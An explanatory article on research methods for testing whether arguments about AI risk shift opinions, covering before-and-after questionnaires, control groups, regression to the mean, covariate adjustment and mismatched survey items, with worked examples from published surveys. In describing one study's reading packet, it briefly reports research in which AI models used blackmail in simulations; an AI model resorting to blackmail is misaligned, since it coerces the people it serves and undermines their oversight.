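# Measuring whether arguments about AI risk change opinions: before-and-after questionnaires, matched questions and the validity of persuasion studies

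## What does it mean for an argument about AI risk to change someone's opinion?

An argument about AI risk is a case that artificial intelligence could seriously harm people. It can be an article, a talk, a book or a video. Some concern harms already under way, such as disinformation. In the starkest, companies build a superintelligence, meaning a system that outdoes people at nearly every mental task, and fail to control it, and humanity goes extinct. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI ranks that danger with nuclear war and calls for a ban on developing such systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argues on *Do not accept*, a campaign site it launched in autumn 2026, that AI companies do not understand the systems they build, are already losing control of them and keep breaking their safety promises.

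People who worry about AI risk disagree about which arguments work. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted that MIRI's campaign film would convince newcomers, because it gives no reason why superintelligence would threaten what they love. Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies. Researchers can settle such a dispute with a persuasion experiment, in which they expose people to a message and measure whether it affects their answers to questions.

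Campaigners run such studies to decide what to say and where to spend money. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes showing news articles and videos to 500 American and Dutch adults to learn whether mass media raise awareness of extinction risk. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to find the AI harms most likely to mobilise the public. Social Change Lab, a British research group, asked donors for $52,750 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on the grants site Manifund, because polls kept finding concern about AI while few people joined campaigns. Academics may ask a different question. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists, studied whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the damage AI does now, and they give their answer in the title of their paper, *Existential risk narratives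 about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their experiments included more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, by the University of Zurich's count. Forecasting researchers, who collect probability estimates from many people, want to know whether a good argument brings the views of sceptics and worriers closer together.

### The effect of an argument

Suppose a woman reads an article about AI risk and then puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 25%. People in the field call such an estimate, for extinction or a comparable catastrophe, a P(doom). Her 25% says little about the article, since she may have thought so for years. The effect of the article on her is her answer after reading it minus the answer she would have given at the same moment without it. If she would otherwise have said 12%, the effect is 13 percentage points. In symbols,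 for a person *i*:

effect on *i* = *Y*ᵢ(read the article) − *Y*ᵢ(did not read it)

where both values of *Y* are answers to the same question at the same time. This is the ordinary definition of an effect in the social sciences. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, define an effect as "the difference between what did happen and what would have happened".

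The words "at the same moment" matter because opinions can change over time even without the article. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. A liberal who read an alarming book in 2023 might well report more concern three years later even if the book had no effect.

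Once someone has read an article about AI risk, researchers cannot observe how that person would have answered without reading it. Every study of persuasion therefore has to estimate that answer, either from other people who did not read the article or from the same people before they read it. Shadish and colleagues illustrate these two substitutes with phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that causes lasting mental disability unless an infant starts a special diet within weeks of birth. Doctors could in principle compare infants on the diet with similar infants off it, but those are different children. Or they could compare the same infants before and after the diet begins, but by then the children are older and some of the damage is permanent. Each substitute introduces its own errors, and much of study design consists of choosing and combining them.

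Either way, researchers can at best estimate an average effect over many people, which can hide how individuals changed. If an article raises P(doom) by ten percentage points for half its readers and lowers it by ten for the other half, its average effect is zero, even though every reader's opinion changed.

### The lighthouse study

Suppose a campaign group runs a persuasion experiment on its 1,000-word article, which argues that companies will not be able to control AI systems much smarter than people. The group recruits 400 adults online and first gives them a questionnaire, called the pretest. One question reads: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" Survey researchers call a question or statement, together with its answer options, an item.

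A computer then randomly assigns the 400 people to two groups of 200. The first group reads the article being tested, called the treatment text. The second reads the control text, an article of the same length about the history of lighthouses that doesn't mention AI. Everyone then answers the questionnaire again, which is the post-test.

| Average answer to the extinction item | Pretest | Post-test |
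|---|---|---|
| Read the AI article | 15% | 22% |
| Read the lighthouse article | 15% | 17% |

Answers rose by seven points, to 22%, among readers of the AI article and by two points, to 17%, among readers of the lighthouse article. The lighthouse article is unlikely to have caused the two-point rise, but perhaps the first questionnaire prompted that group to think about AI risk. The lighthouse group's 17% is the best available estimate of what the AI group would have said at the post-test without the AI article, so the article's estimated effect is 22 − 17 = 5 points.

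The estimate depends on random assignment. Because chance decides who reads which article, the two groups will tend to be similar in age, politics, earlier reading and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If participants had picked their own article, people already anxious about AI would have tended to pick the one about AI.

Self-selected audiences can be very unusual. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard talk by Soares, MIRI's president, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median attendee put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Self-selection probably accounts for much of that gap, though the questions were worded somewhat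 differently and asked more than two years apart.

### Belief, feeling, policy preference and action

In everyday speech "opinion" covers several different things, and an argument may shift one of them and leave the others where they were. The lighthouse study could measure any of these:

| Outcome | What it is | How the lighthouse study could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What a person thinks is true or likely | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" |
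| Feeling | An emotional response, such as worry | "How worried are you that AI will cause human extinction?" (from "not at all" to "extremely") |
| Policy preference | What a person wants governments or companies to do | "Governments should ban the development of superintelligent AI." (from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") |
| Action | What a person does | A link to a real petition for such a ban, with a count of who signs |

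Journalists easily confuse belief in a risk with fear of it. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of poll respondents saw at least a moderate risk, which is a belief. The same day, Common Dreams covered what was apparently the same poll under a headline about an emotion, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Some of those respondents surely were afraid, but a person who puts the risk at 5% can be more afraid than one who puts it at 40%.

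Policy preferences are distinct from both. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 13% wanted the standards without reporting the concern. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the attendees whom Kestin and Soares could match across both questionnaires agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. More than a third therefore endorsed the priority while holding a lower estimate, which is consistent because a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be reason enough for most people. People can also want caution without supporting a particular measure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September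 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is much less than ControlAI asks for.

Action is the outcome that campaigners usually care about most, and the other three may not predict it well. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions, then recorded how far people supported a petition and whether they signed it. The conversations increased both support and signatures, but the versions that increased support most were not the ones that increased signatures most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. The petitions also concerned causes such as nuclear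 disarmament and animal welfare rather than AI risk. Even so, the results are a reason not to infer from a change in someone's attitude that they will sign a petition.

A stated intention to act falls between a preference and an action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, describes a March 2026 trial in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed. Signing takes more effort than ticking a box marked "willing", though still not much.

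### From answers to a conclusion

After the lighthouse study, the campaign group wants to announce that its article makes people take AI risk more seriously. Its evidence is 400 pairs of questionnaires. To support the announcement, the group must infer that the answers really changed, that the article caused the change, and that the answers reflect the opinion named in the announcement. Social scientists judge such inferences by their validity. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, the second chapter of Shadish, Cook and Campbell's textbook (2002), defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. On this definition, validity is a property of inferences, not of designs, so a researcher can still draw a false conclusion from a flawless experiment.

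Statistical conclusion validity concerns the first step, which is whether the treatment and the answers are related, and how strongly. People's P(doom) answers vary widely, so two groups will differ a little by chance. Suppose the standard deviation of the answers in the lighthouse study is 22 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is then 22 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval around the five-point estimate runs from about 0.7 to 9.3. The article probably had some effect, but the researchers cannot tell whether it was trivial or large.

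Internal validity is the question of whether the arguments caused the change in answers. The Harvard survey gives strong evidence that answers changed, but weaker evidence about why. Of the 89 people whose questionnaires Kestin and Soares matched, 29 gave a higher probability after the event and six a lower one, a split too lopsided to put down to chance. But everyone in the room heard the talk, so there is no comparison group to show how answers would have changed without it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may also have felt social pressure to report higher estimates. Two findings support the arguments as the cause. The questionnaires were too close together for much outside news to intervene, and upward shifts were most common among people new to the subject, whom the arguments had the best chance of surprising. However, newcomers may also be the quickest to go along with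 a speaker, so this pattern does not establish that the arguments changed their answers.

A construct is the opinion or belief that a questionnaire item is meant to measure. Construct validity suffers when a study's conclusion names a different one. Existential Risk Observatory concluded that media items raise "awareness" of AI risk, but one of its two measures was P(doom), and it counted any increase, however small, as a gain in awareness. Being aware of an argument is different from believing its conclusion. A reader who meets the case for extinction risk for the first time, understands it and finds it weak has become more aware, yet by this measure the article had no effect on her. The average P(doom) of the 500 participants rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and "readers gave higher probabilities" would have been a safer description of that result. The lighthouse group risks the same mistake with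 "take AI risk more seriously", a phrase that could mean any of the four outcomes, although its item measured only a belief.

These three steps apply only to the people and texts in the study. External validity concerns whether the effect would hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures. Campaigners usually need it, because they test a message on a few hundred people in order to use it on millions. The participants in the lighthouse study read 1,000 words because someone asked them to, whereas a cinema audience waiting for the main feature has not agreed to pay attention. The first possible failure listed in Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund is that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilise anyone outside them.

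## Which comparison shows that the argument made the difference?

In the lighthouse study, researchers can compare people's answers after reading the AI article with their earlier answers or with the answers of people who read about lighthouses. Many studies include only one of these comparisons, because a pretest lengthens the questionnaire and a control group means paying people to read something irrelevant. The choice limits what researchers can conclude about the article.

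In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley checked 16 research designs for 12 common threats to valid inference. Social scientists still use their vocabulary. Four of the designs matter most for testing arguments about AI risk.

### One group, before and after

> Everyone: pretest → AI article → post-test

In the simplest design, everyone reads the same text. The researcher subtracts each person's pretest answer from their post-test answer to get a change score, then reports the average. For the AI group in the lighthouse study, the average change is 22 − 15 = 7 points.

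This comparison uses a person's earlier answer to estimate what she would have said later without the article. The seven-point difference therefore includes the article's effect and anything else that changed answers between the two questionnaires. Campbell and Stanley (1966) classed the design as "pre-experimental", and Wuensch (2022), in *The Pretest-Posttest Design With No Control Group*, attributes the label to the design's serious problems, including history, maturation and regression to the mean.

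History means outside events that change people's answers between the pretest and the post-test. Public awareness of AI risk shows how large such changes can be. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts as aware anyone who names AI, robots or computers. In Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), the results run as follows:

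| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The survey measures what people volunteer without being shown an article or video first. With about 300 respondents each time, the latest ten-point rise has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points, so awareness very probably grew. The Observatory guesses that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI caused the rise. If a campaign group had surveyed people in December 2025, posted them a leaflet, and surveyed them again when the figure had reached 34%, the leaflet would have appeared to raise awareness by ten points even if nobody had read it.

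The group could not fix this by subtracting a typical amount of drift, because drift is irregular. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026. The useless leaflet would have looked very effective between 2022 and 2023, but not after that.

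How much opinions drift over time also depends on the question. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the share choosing AI rose from 7% to 17% in 15 months. Yet people became no more likely to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. In the United States, YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race rose over a few months, while the share of people expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

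History is a much smaller worry when the two questionnaires are fifteen minutes apart. Even the Observatory's recent ten-point rise was only about a point a month, if it was steady. A study that runs for several days is more exposed, because an event can happen between the questionnaires. For example, the September 2026 poll that The Express Tribune covered followed warnings from industry figures. If researchers had given a pretest before those warnings and a post-test after them, they could easily have credited their own article with a change that the warnings caused.

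Maturation covers changes that come from within people as time passes, such as learning, growing older, getting used to things or getting tired. Students on a ten-week course about AI risk will probably also use chatbots during those weeks, and may become more impressed by AI, or less afraid of it, for reasons unrelated to the lectures. Even within a single survey, someone may answer the fortieth question more carelessly than the second. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a university textbook chapter, reports that depressed patients on waiting lists improved by an average of 10 to 15% before they received any treatment. A therapist who compared patients only with their earlier selves would therefore attribute to the treatment some improvement that would have happened without it.

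Regression to the mean can produce a false result even if nothing happens and nobody's opinion changes. People's answers wobble. Someone who generally thinks the risk is about 10% might write 5% on one occasion and 15% on another. A group chosen for its very low answers will include many people who happened to answer low that day, and their next answers will on average be higher. If the average and the spread of answers are the same both times, a good approximation is:

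expected second answer = mean + *r* × (first answer − mean)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is 1 if people keep exactly their places relative to one another and 0 if the first answer is no guide to the second. Suppose the mean P(doom) is 15%, *r* is 0.8, and a campaign group recruits only sceptics, whose pretest answers average 2%. Even if the group shows them no argument, their expected post-test average is 15 + 0.8 × (2 − 15) = 4.6%, more than double their pretest average. People who started at 60% would fall to 51% on average. A researcher who divided her sample by pretest answers might wrongly conclude that the article alarms sceptics and calms the worried.

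### The Existential Risk Observatory's studies

The Observatory's first study of media messages, written by Alexia Georgiadis and published in March 2023, used the one-group design in ten surveys, with no control group. Each survey had 50 participants, American or Dutch adults recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. Each participant completed a single online form containing the pretest questions, one media item and the post-test questions. The items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video of Elon Musk, a 500-word explainer from Vox and two articles from the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

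Existential Risk Observatory used two measures. The first was the list of three possible causes of extinction. A participant counted as more aware if she ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time. By this measure, 26% to 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the survey, and the average was 40%. The second measure was P(doom) over the next century, which rose on average from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised awareness more than articles did, and women's opinions changed more than men's.

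The 6.8-point rise is much too large to be chance in a sample of 500. Because everyone answered both questionnaires in one form, history and maturation had little time to affect the answers. Regression to the mean should not affect the overall average either, since the Observatory did not select people for their low initial answers. The remaining threats come from the survey itself. A person who has just answered questions about extinction may think harder about it the second time, or may guess what the researchers hope to see. In the lighthouse study the control group went up by two points, but the Observatory had no control group, so it could not measure the equivalent rise. The articles and videos very likely caused some of the 6.8 points, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

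The rule for classifying individuals has a different flaw. On the probability question, the Observatory counted any rise as an effect and counted both "no change" and a fall as "no effect". If 100 people answered that questionnaire twice with only a blank page in between, perhaps 30 would repeat their first number, 35 would go a little higher and 35 a little lower. The average would not change, but under this rule the blank page would be counted as raising awareness in 35% of readers. More generally, if a share *q* of people repeat their answer and the rest are equally likely to go up or down, an effect is counted in (1 − *q*)/2 of all respondents on average. A treatment text that made people less worried could not score below zero, because falls never count against it.

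These answers are likely to vary between questionnaires even if the article has no effect. In the comments on Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the poster says that many people asked for a probability "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI. Such a person could easily answer 10% before reading the article and 20% after it.

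When the 2023 study appeared on a discussion forum, a reader called Vasco objected that the rule ignored negative effects and treated a tiny rise the same as a huge one. He suggested using the average change instead. The authors replied that they had also examined average changes, between countries and between surveys, and should have made this clearer in their methodology. That is a fair answer for the headline average, because the 6.8-point rise includes the people whose answers fell. His objection still applies to any percentage of "more aware" readers calculated by the rule, and using an average does not make up for the missing control group.

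The objection is weaker against the range of 26% to 64%, because that range comes from asking participants to list causes of extinction. When Existential Risk Observatory first asked, more than 90% of participants did not mention AI. If they had answered afresh the second time, with the same small chance of naming AI, only about 7% would have looked newly aware, so random variation cannot explain the average of 40%. But participants had just read or watched something about AI and extinction before they were asked again, and many would have thought of AI whether or not they found the argument convincing.

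In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson reports a pilot study in which 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after reading a three-minute article. Requiring at least a moderate change excludes the smallest fluctuations, but the figure still counts only people who moved in the hoped-for direction. To interpret it, a reader also needs the share who became less concerned and, ideally, both shares for people who read something else. Kestin and Soares reported the share of their Harvard audience who became less concerned.

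In April 2023 Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys of 50 Americans each, again without a control group, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Average answers to both the probability and concern questions rose in every survey. The average probability rose by 11 points among readers of a Time article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development shut down, but by only about 4 points for another Time article and for one from Fox News. The Observatory suggested that outlets people trust are more persuasive, but acknowledged that the probability results partly conflicted with this. The largest increase and one of the smallest both came from Time articles, so distrust of the outlet can't easily explain the difference.

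The differences between the seven items may mean very little. If the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between pretest and post-test, the average change in a group of 50 has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Seven equally persuasive items would then typically show a gap of about six points between the highest and the lowest by chance, and the observed gap was seven. The spread from 26% to 64% in the first study is harder to attribute to chance, which would typically produce a gap of about 21 points among ten such surveys. Some of those items probably worked better than others, or else the participants differed, since some surveys were Dutch and others American.

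### Randomised groups, measured only afterwards

> Group A, chosen by chance: AI article → questionnaire
>
> Group B, chosen by chance: lighthouse article → questionnaire

A control group lets researchers subtract the changes that would have happened without the argument. A frightening news story during the study would affect both groups, as would fatigue and regression to the mean.

Comparing two groups shows the argument's effect only if both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is why researchers have to assign people to groups at random. YouGov found that liberals became much more worried about AI ending humanity between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives did not. Suppose researchers gave a book about AI risk to a university town in 2023 and used a more conservative town as the comparison. By 2026, worry would probably have risen more in the university town even if nobody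 there had read the book. Random assignment guards against this by spreading liberals and conservatives about evenly across the two groups.

The estimate is the average answer in group A minus the average in group B, which is again five points. Researchers can show that the article changed opinions without asking what people thought beforehand, because group B's answers stand in for what group A would have answered without the article.

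The design also avoids any distortion that a pretest might cause, but without a pretest researchers cannot tell whether the article worked mainly on sceptics or on people who were already worried. Bias from dropouts is also harder to detect. If anxious people abandon the AI article halfway through, the remaining readers will have started out calmer than the lighthouse group, and the study will underestimate the article's effect. A pretest would show that the people who left were more worried to begin with.

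The groups can also differ by chance. Random assignment makes them alike on average over many repetitions, but in any one study, group A may contain more people who already worry about AI risk. The standard error accounts for this, which makes the confidence interval wide.

### Randomised groups, measured before and after

> Group A, chosen by chance: pretest → AI article → post-test
>
> Group B, chosen by chance: pretest → lighthouse article → post-test

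The full lighthouse study uses this design. With a pretest, researchers can see how unequal the groups were at the start and correct for it. One correction, the difference in differences, is the average change in the treatment group minus the average change in the control group. For the original figures, it is (22 − 15) − (17 − 15) = 5 points. This matches the post-test comparison because both groups happened to start at 15%.

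Now suppose chance had been less kind, and the AI group had started at 16% and the lighthouse group at 14%. Let the article's true effect still be five points, let everybody's answers drift up by two, and let *r* be 0.8. The AI group began one point above the average of 15%. By the formula for regression to the mean, only 0.8 of that point should remain at the post-test, so the group's expected average is 15 + 0.8 + 2 + 5 = 22.8%. For the lighthouse group it is 15 − 0.8 + 2 = 16.2%. Researchers could analyse those results in three ways:

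| Analysis | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Post-test only | 22.8 − 16.2 | 6.6 points |
| Difference in differences | (22.8 − 16) − (16.2 − 14) | 4.6 points |
| Covariate adjustment | (22.8 − 16.2) − 0.8 × (16 − 14) | 5.0 points |

A comparison of post-test answers alone attributes the AI group's head start to the article. The difference in differences subtracts the whole two-point head start, which is too much because part of it was random variation that would have disappeared anyway. Covariate adjustment (ANCOVA) subtracts only the part that is expected to persist. Researchers do not know *r* in advance, so they fit a regression that predicts each post-test answer from the person's group and pretest answer, and this estimates how much of the head start to subtract.

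All three methods are unbiased in a randomised study. Over many repetitions, their estimates would each average five points, and they differ only in how far a single study's estimate is likely to be from that figure. If people choose their own article, the methods are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because the groups may differ at the start for lasting reasons. The difference in differences and covariate adjustment can then give conflicting answers, and no statistical test can determine which is right.

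Even with a pretest and a control group, some other explanations remain possible. Readers of the AI article have more reason than readers of the lighthouse article to guess that the researchers want them to be more worried. The pretest may also change how people read the AI article. If it does, the five points measure the article's effect on people who have just answered questions about extinction, which most readers have not done.

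### How much precision a pretest buys

Precision matters because a short article may shift answers by only a few points, while people's answers range from 0 to 100. Suppose each group has *n* people, and the answers have standard deviation *s* at both the pretest and the post-test, with correlation *r* between them.

Start with the post-test alone. A single answer has variance *s*², so the average of *n* answers has variance *s*²/*n*. The estimate is the difference between two independent averages, and their variances add:

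variance (post-test only) = 2*s*²/*n*

A change score contains two answers, each with its own variance. Subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common, so the variance of one person's change score is *s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*² = 2*s*²(1 − *r*). Dividing by *n* and adding the two groups gives:

variance (change scores) = 4*s*²(1 − *r*)/*n*

Covariate adjustment uses the pretest to predict the post-test. The pretest accounts for a share *r*² of the variance in post-test answers, which leaves *s*²(1 − *r*²) unexplained for each person. Hence, in reasonably large samples:

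variance (covariate adjustment) = 2*s*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*

*Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post design with one post-treatment measurement* (Wan, 2020) generalizes the formulas above to allow for unequal groups and for a spread that changes between the two measurements.

Suppose *s* is 25 points, *r* is 0.8 and there are 500 people in each group. The variances are 2.5 for the post-test alone, 1.0 for change scores and 0.9 for covariate adjustment, which give standard errors of about 1.58, 1.00 and 0.95 points. To get a standard error of 0.95 without a pretest, researchers would need almost 1,400 people in each group.

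How much a pretest helps depends on the correlation. These are the standard errors, in points, for the same 1,000 people:

| Correlation *r* | Post-test only | Change scores | Covariate adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

When the correlation *r* between first and second answers is below 0.5, change scores are less precise than ignoring the pretest, because subtracting a noisy first answer adds more error than it removes. In these formulas, covariate adjustment is always at least as precise as either alternative. Its variance is (1 + *r*)/2 times that of change scores, so its advantage over them is large when answers are unstable and almost disappears when they are stable. A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for one question asked twice within 15 minutes. Over several months it would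 probably be lower, and covariate adjustment would matter more.

If *r* is 0.8 in the lighthouse study, covariate adjustment cuts the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.3. The confidence interval narrows from about 0.7 to 9.3 points to about 2.4 to 7.6 points. The campaign group could then rule out a trivial effect without recruiting more people.

The method of analysis can determine whether researchers detect an effect. Wan simulated a weight-loss trial with 90 people in each group, a correlation of 0.9 between starting and final weights, and a true difference of three kilograms. Comparing only final weights gave an estimate of 3.1 kilograms with a standard error of 2.1, which is compatible with no effect. With the same simulated patients, change scores and covariate adjustment both gave a statistically significant estimate of about 2.4 kilograms, with a standard error below 1. Wan also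 considered treatments that affect some people more than others, as an argument about AI surely does. In that case, the usual standard errors from simple covariate adjustment are still valid if the groups are equal in size. If the groups are unequal, researchers should use standard errors that allow for different amounts of variation in each group.

Without a control group, a precise estimate can be misleading. The average change in a single group has variance 2*s*²(1 − *r*)/*n*. If the Observatory's 500 participants had the same spread and correlation as in the example, the standard error of its 6.8-point rise would be only 0.7. If the Observatory had split them into treatment and control groups of 250 each, the standard error from change scores would have doubled to 1.4. The one-group estimate is more precise, but it combines the effect of the article with the effects of everything else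 that happened between the two questionnaires.

### The Solomon four-group design

> Group A, chosen by chance: pretest → AI article → post-test
>
> Group B, chosen by chance: pretest → lighthouse article → post-test
>
> Group C, chosen by chance: AI article → post-test
>
> Group D, chosen by chance: lighthouse article → post-test

Pretests improve precision but may change how people respond to what they read next, which researchers call pretest sensitisation. The psychologist Richard Solomon published a design in 1949 that measures this. It runs the experiment with a pretest and without one at the same time, and chance decides which version each person gets. The post-test results might look like this:

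| | AI article | Lighthouse article | Effect of the AI article |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pretest | 22% | 17% | 5 points |
| Without pretest | 18% | 15% | 3 points |

The lighthouse column shows the effect of the pretest alone. Neither group in it read anything about AI, but people who answered the questions beforehand ended up two points higher than people who did not. Sensitisation is the difference between the article's effect with the pretest and its effect without it, 5 − 3 = 2 points. In this invented case, the article would move an ordinary reader by three points, but a researcher who ran only the pretested half would have reported five.

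The drawback is that the difference between two effects is much harder to measure than either effect. If the same 1,000 people are divided into four groups of 250, with *s* at 25 and *r* at 0.8, the effect in the pretested half has a standard error of 1.3 points after covariate adjustment. The effect in the other half has a standard error of 2.2 points, because there is no pretest to adjust for. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the study could not reliably detect a two-point sensitisation effect. Reducing that standard error to one point would take about 6,800 people.

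Even a Solomon study of that size would not remove all of the earlier doubts. Participants in all four groups know they are in a study, and people in groups A and C can still guess what the researchers hope to find. For a campaign group with a budget for 1,000 participants, a study with two pretested groups will usually be better value.

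## Why must the questions before and after be identical?

A change score measures a change in opinion only if both answers are to the same question. Researchers sometimes switch questions on purpose, because people who see a question twice may repeat their first answer. But switching questions introduces another error, which recruiting more people does not reduce.

The error arises because some statements are easier to agree with than others. A moderately worried person might strongly agree that people may come to rely too much on AI, yet be undecided about whether humans will lose control of it. She has one opinion about AI risk and gives two different answers, because one statement claims much more than the other. An item's level is the average answer it draws from people with a given set of opinions, so an item that is easy to agree with has a high level. Each answer then has three parts:

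answer = opinion + item level + noise

Noise is the day-to-day wobble in each person's answers. Suppose researchers use item A before an article and item B after it. Over many people the noise averages out to roughly zero, which leaves:

average pretest answer = average opinion before + level of A

average post-test answer = average opinion after + level of B

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

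average change = change in opinion + (level of B − level of A)

The change in opinion between the questionnaires is the article's effect if nothing else changed opinions in that time. The term in brackets has nothing to do with the article.

Imagine that the campaign group behind the lighthouse study asks people how far they agree with a statement, from 1 to 5. The pretest uses the easy statement about relying on AI and the post-test uses the hard one about losing control. The article works, and raises worry by 0.3 points on either item:

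| Average agreement | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Before the article | 4.2 | 3.0 (never asked) |
| After the article | 4.5 (never asked) | 3.3 |

The group sees only 4.2 before and 3.3 after, and concludes that its article made people 0.9 points less worried. The article actually made them 0.3 points more worried, but the hard item's level is 1.2 points lower, and −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9.

The group could not detect the mistake from its data. If readers would have averaged 3.6 on the hard item beforehand, the same two numbers would mean that worry fell by 0.3. Any effect fits the data, given a suitable difference in levels between the two items, because the group has one equation for two unknowns, the effect and that difference. With 10,000 participants, the group would get a very narrow confidence interval around −0.9 and be more certain of a false result.

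### Different questions around a "Doomsday" packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) contains both kinds of question, so it shows how switching between them affects real answers. The researchers tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, for instance by writing that a model "thinks". They recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

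Each person read one of five packets, assigned at random and seven or eight pages long. Four were neutral explainers. Two covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, which pick what people see on sites such as YouTube. Each topic had one version with human-like language and one without. The fifth packet, called Doomsday, went to 97 of the 815 people. It combined extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report on the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which models used blackmail in simulations. Hou and colleagues included it to check that one reading session could change anybody's answers.

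On some subjects the researchers asked different questions before and after, "to avoid repetition". The pretest items on loss of control included the statement that AI systems "are able to influence people's opinions and decisions", which is hard to dispute. The post-test items included the statement that when AI becomes sufficiently advanced, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". On safety testing, they first asked how far testing an AI system can "eliminate flaws", stop hackers and protect people from harm. Afterwards they asked how far it can prevent misuse, false statements and "unexpected outcomes". A single question about whether AI is good or bad for society stayed the same.

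Hou and colleagues looked only at the people who read the Doomsday packet and tested whether their average answer had changed. They used Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if there was a change by the probability of the data if there was none. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for societal impact and 36.87 for safety testing, both well above 10, their threshold for strong evidence.

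For societal impact, where the item was identical, the large Bayes factor is good evidence that people's answers to one fixed question became more negative. For safety testing, it shows only that answers to the second set of questions were lower than answers to the first. People may think that testing does less to prevent misuse than to remove flaws, in which case confidence would have dropped even if the packet had been blank. A large Bayes factor does not rule this out. On loss of control, agreement fell by 0.75 points among readers of one of the packets about recommendation systems. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.06 for that change, which would give a Bayes factor well over a trillion with the formula Hou and colleagues use. It is hard to believe that an explainer about how Netflix suggests films did so much to calm people's fears of losing control of AI, and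 the statements in the post-test were harder to agree with.

Readers of the neutral packets answered the same mismatched questions, so their average change gives an estimate of the difference in item levels. Subtracting it from the Doomsday group's change leads to quite different conclusions on the three subjects:

| Outcome | Same item both times? | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets | Difference |
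|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | Yes | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing is effective | No | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | No | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

The safety-testing shift gets larger, because the post-test questions on testing seem to have been slightly easier to answer favourably, which masked part of the Doomsday packet's effect. Some of the 0.18 may be a real effect of the neutral packets, since their readers also became 0.10 points more positive about AI's impact on society, and the wording of that question did not change. If the neutral packets raised confidence in testing by a similar amount, the Doomsday packet lowered it by about 0.4 points compared with reading nothing, and by 0.5 compared with reading an explainer. Hou and colleagues were right that the packet lowered people's confidence in testing, although their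 own test could not have established it.

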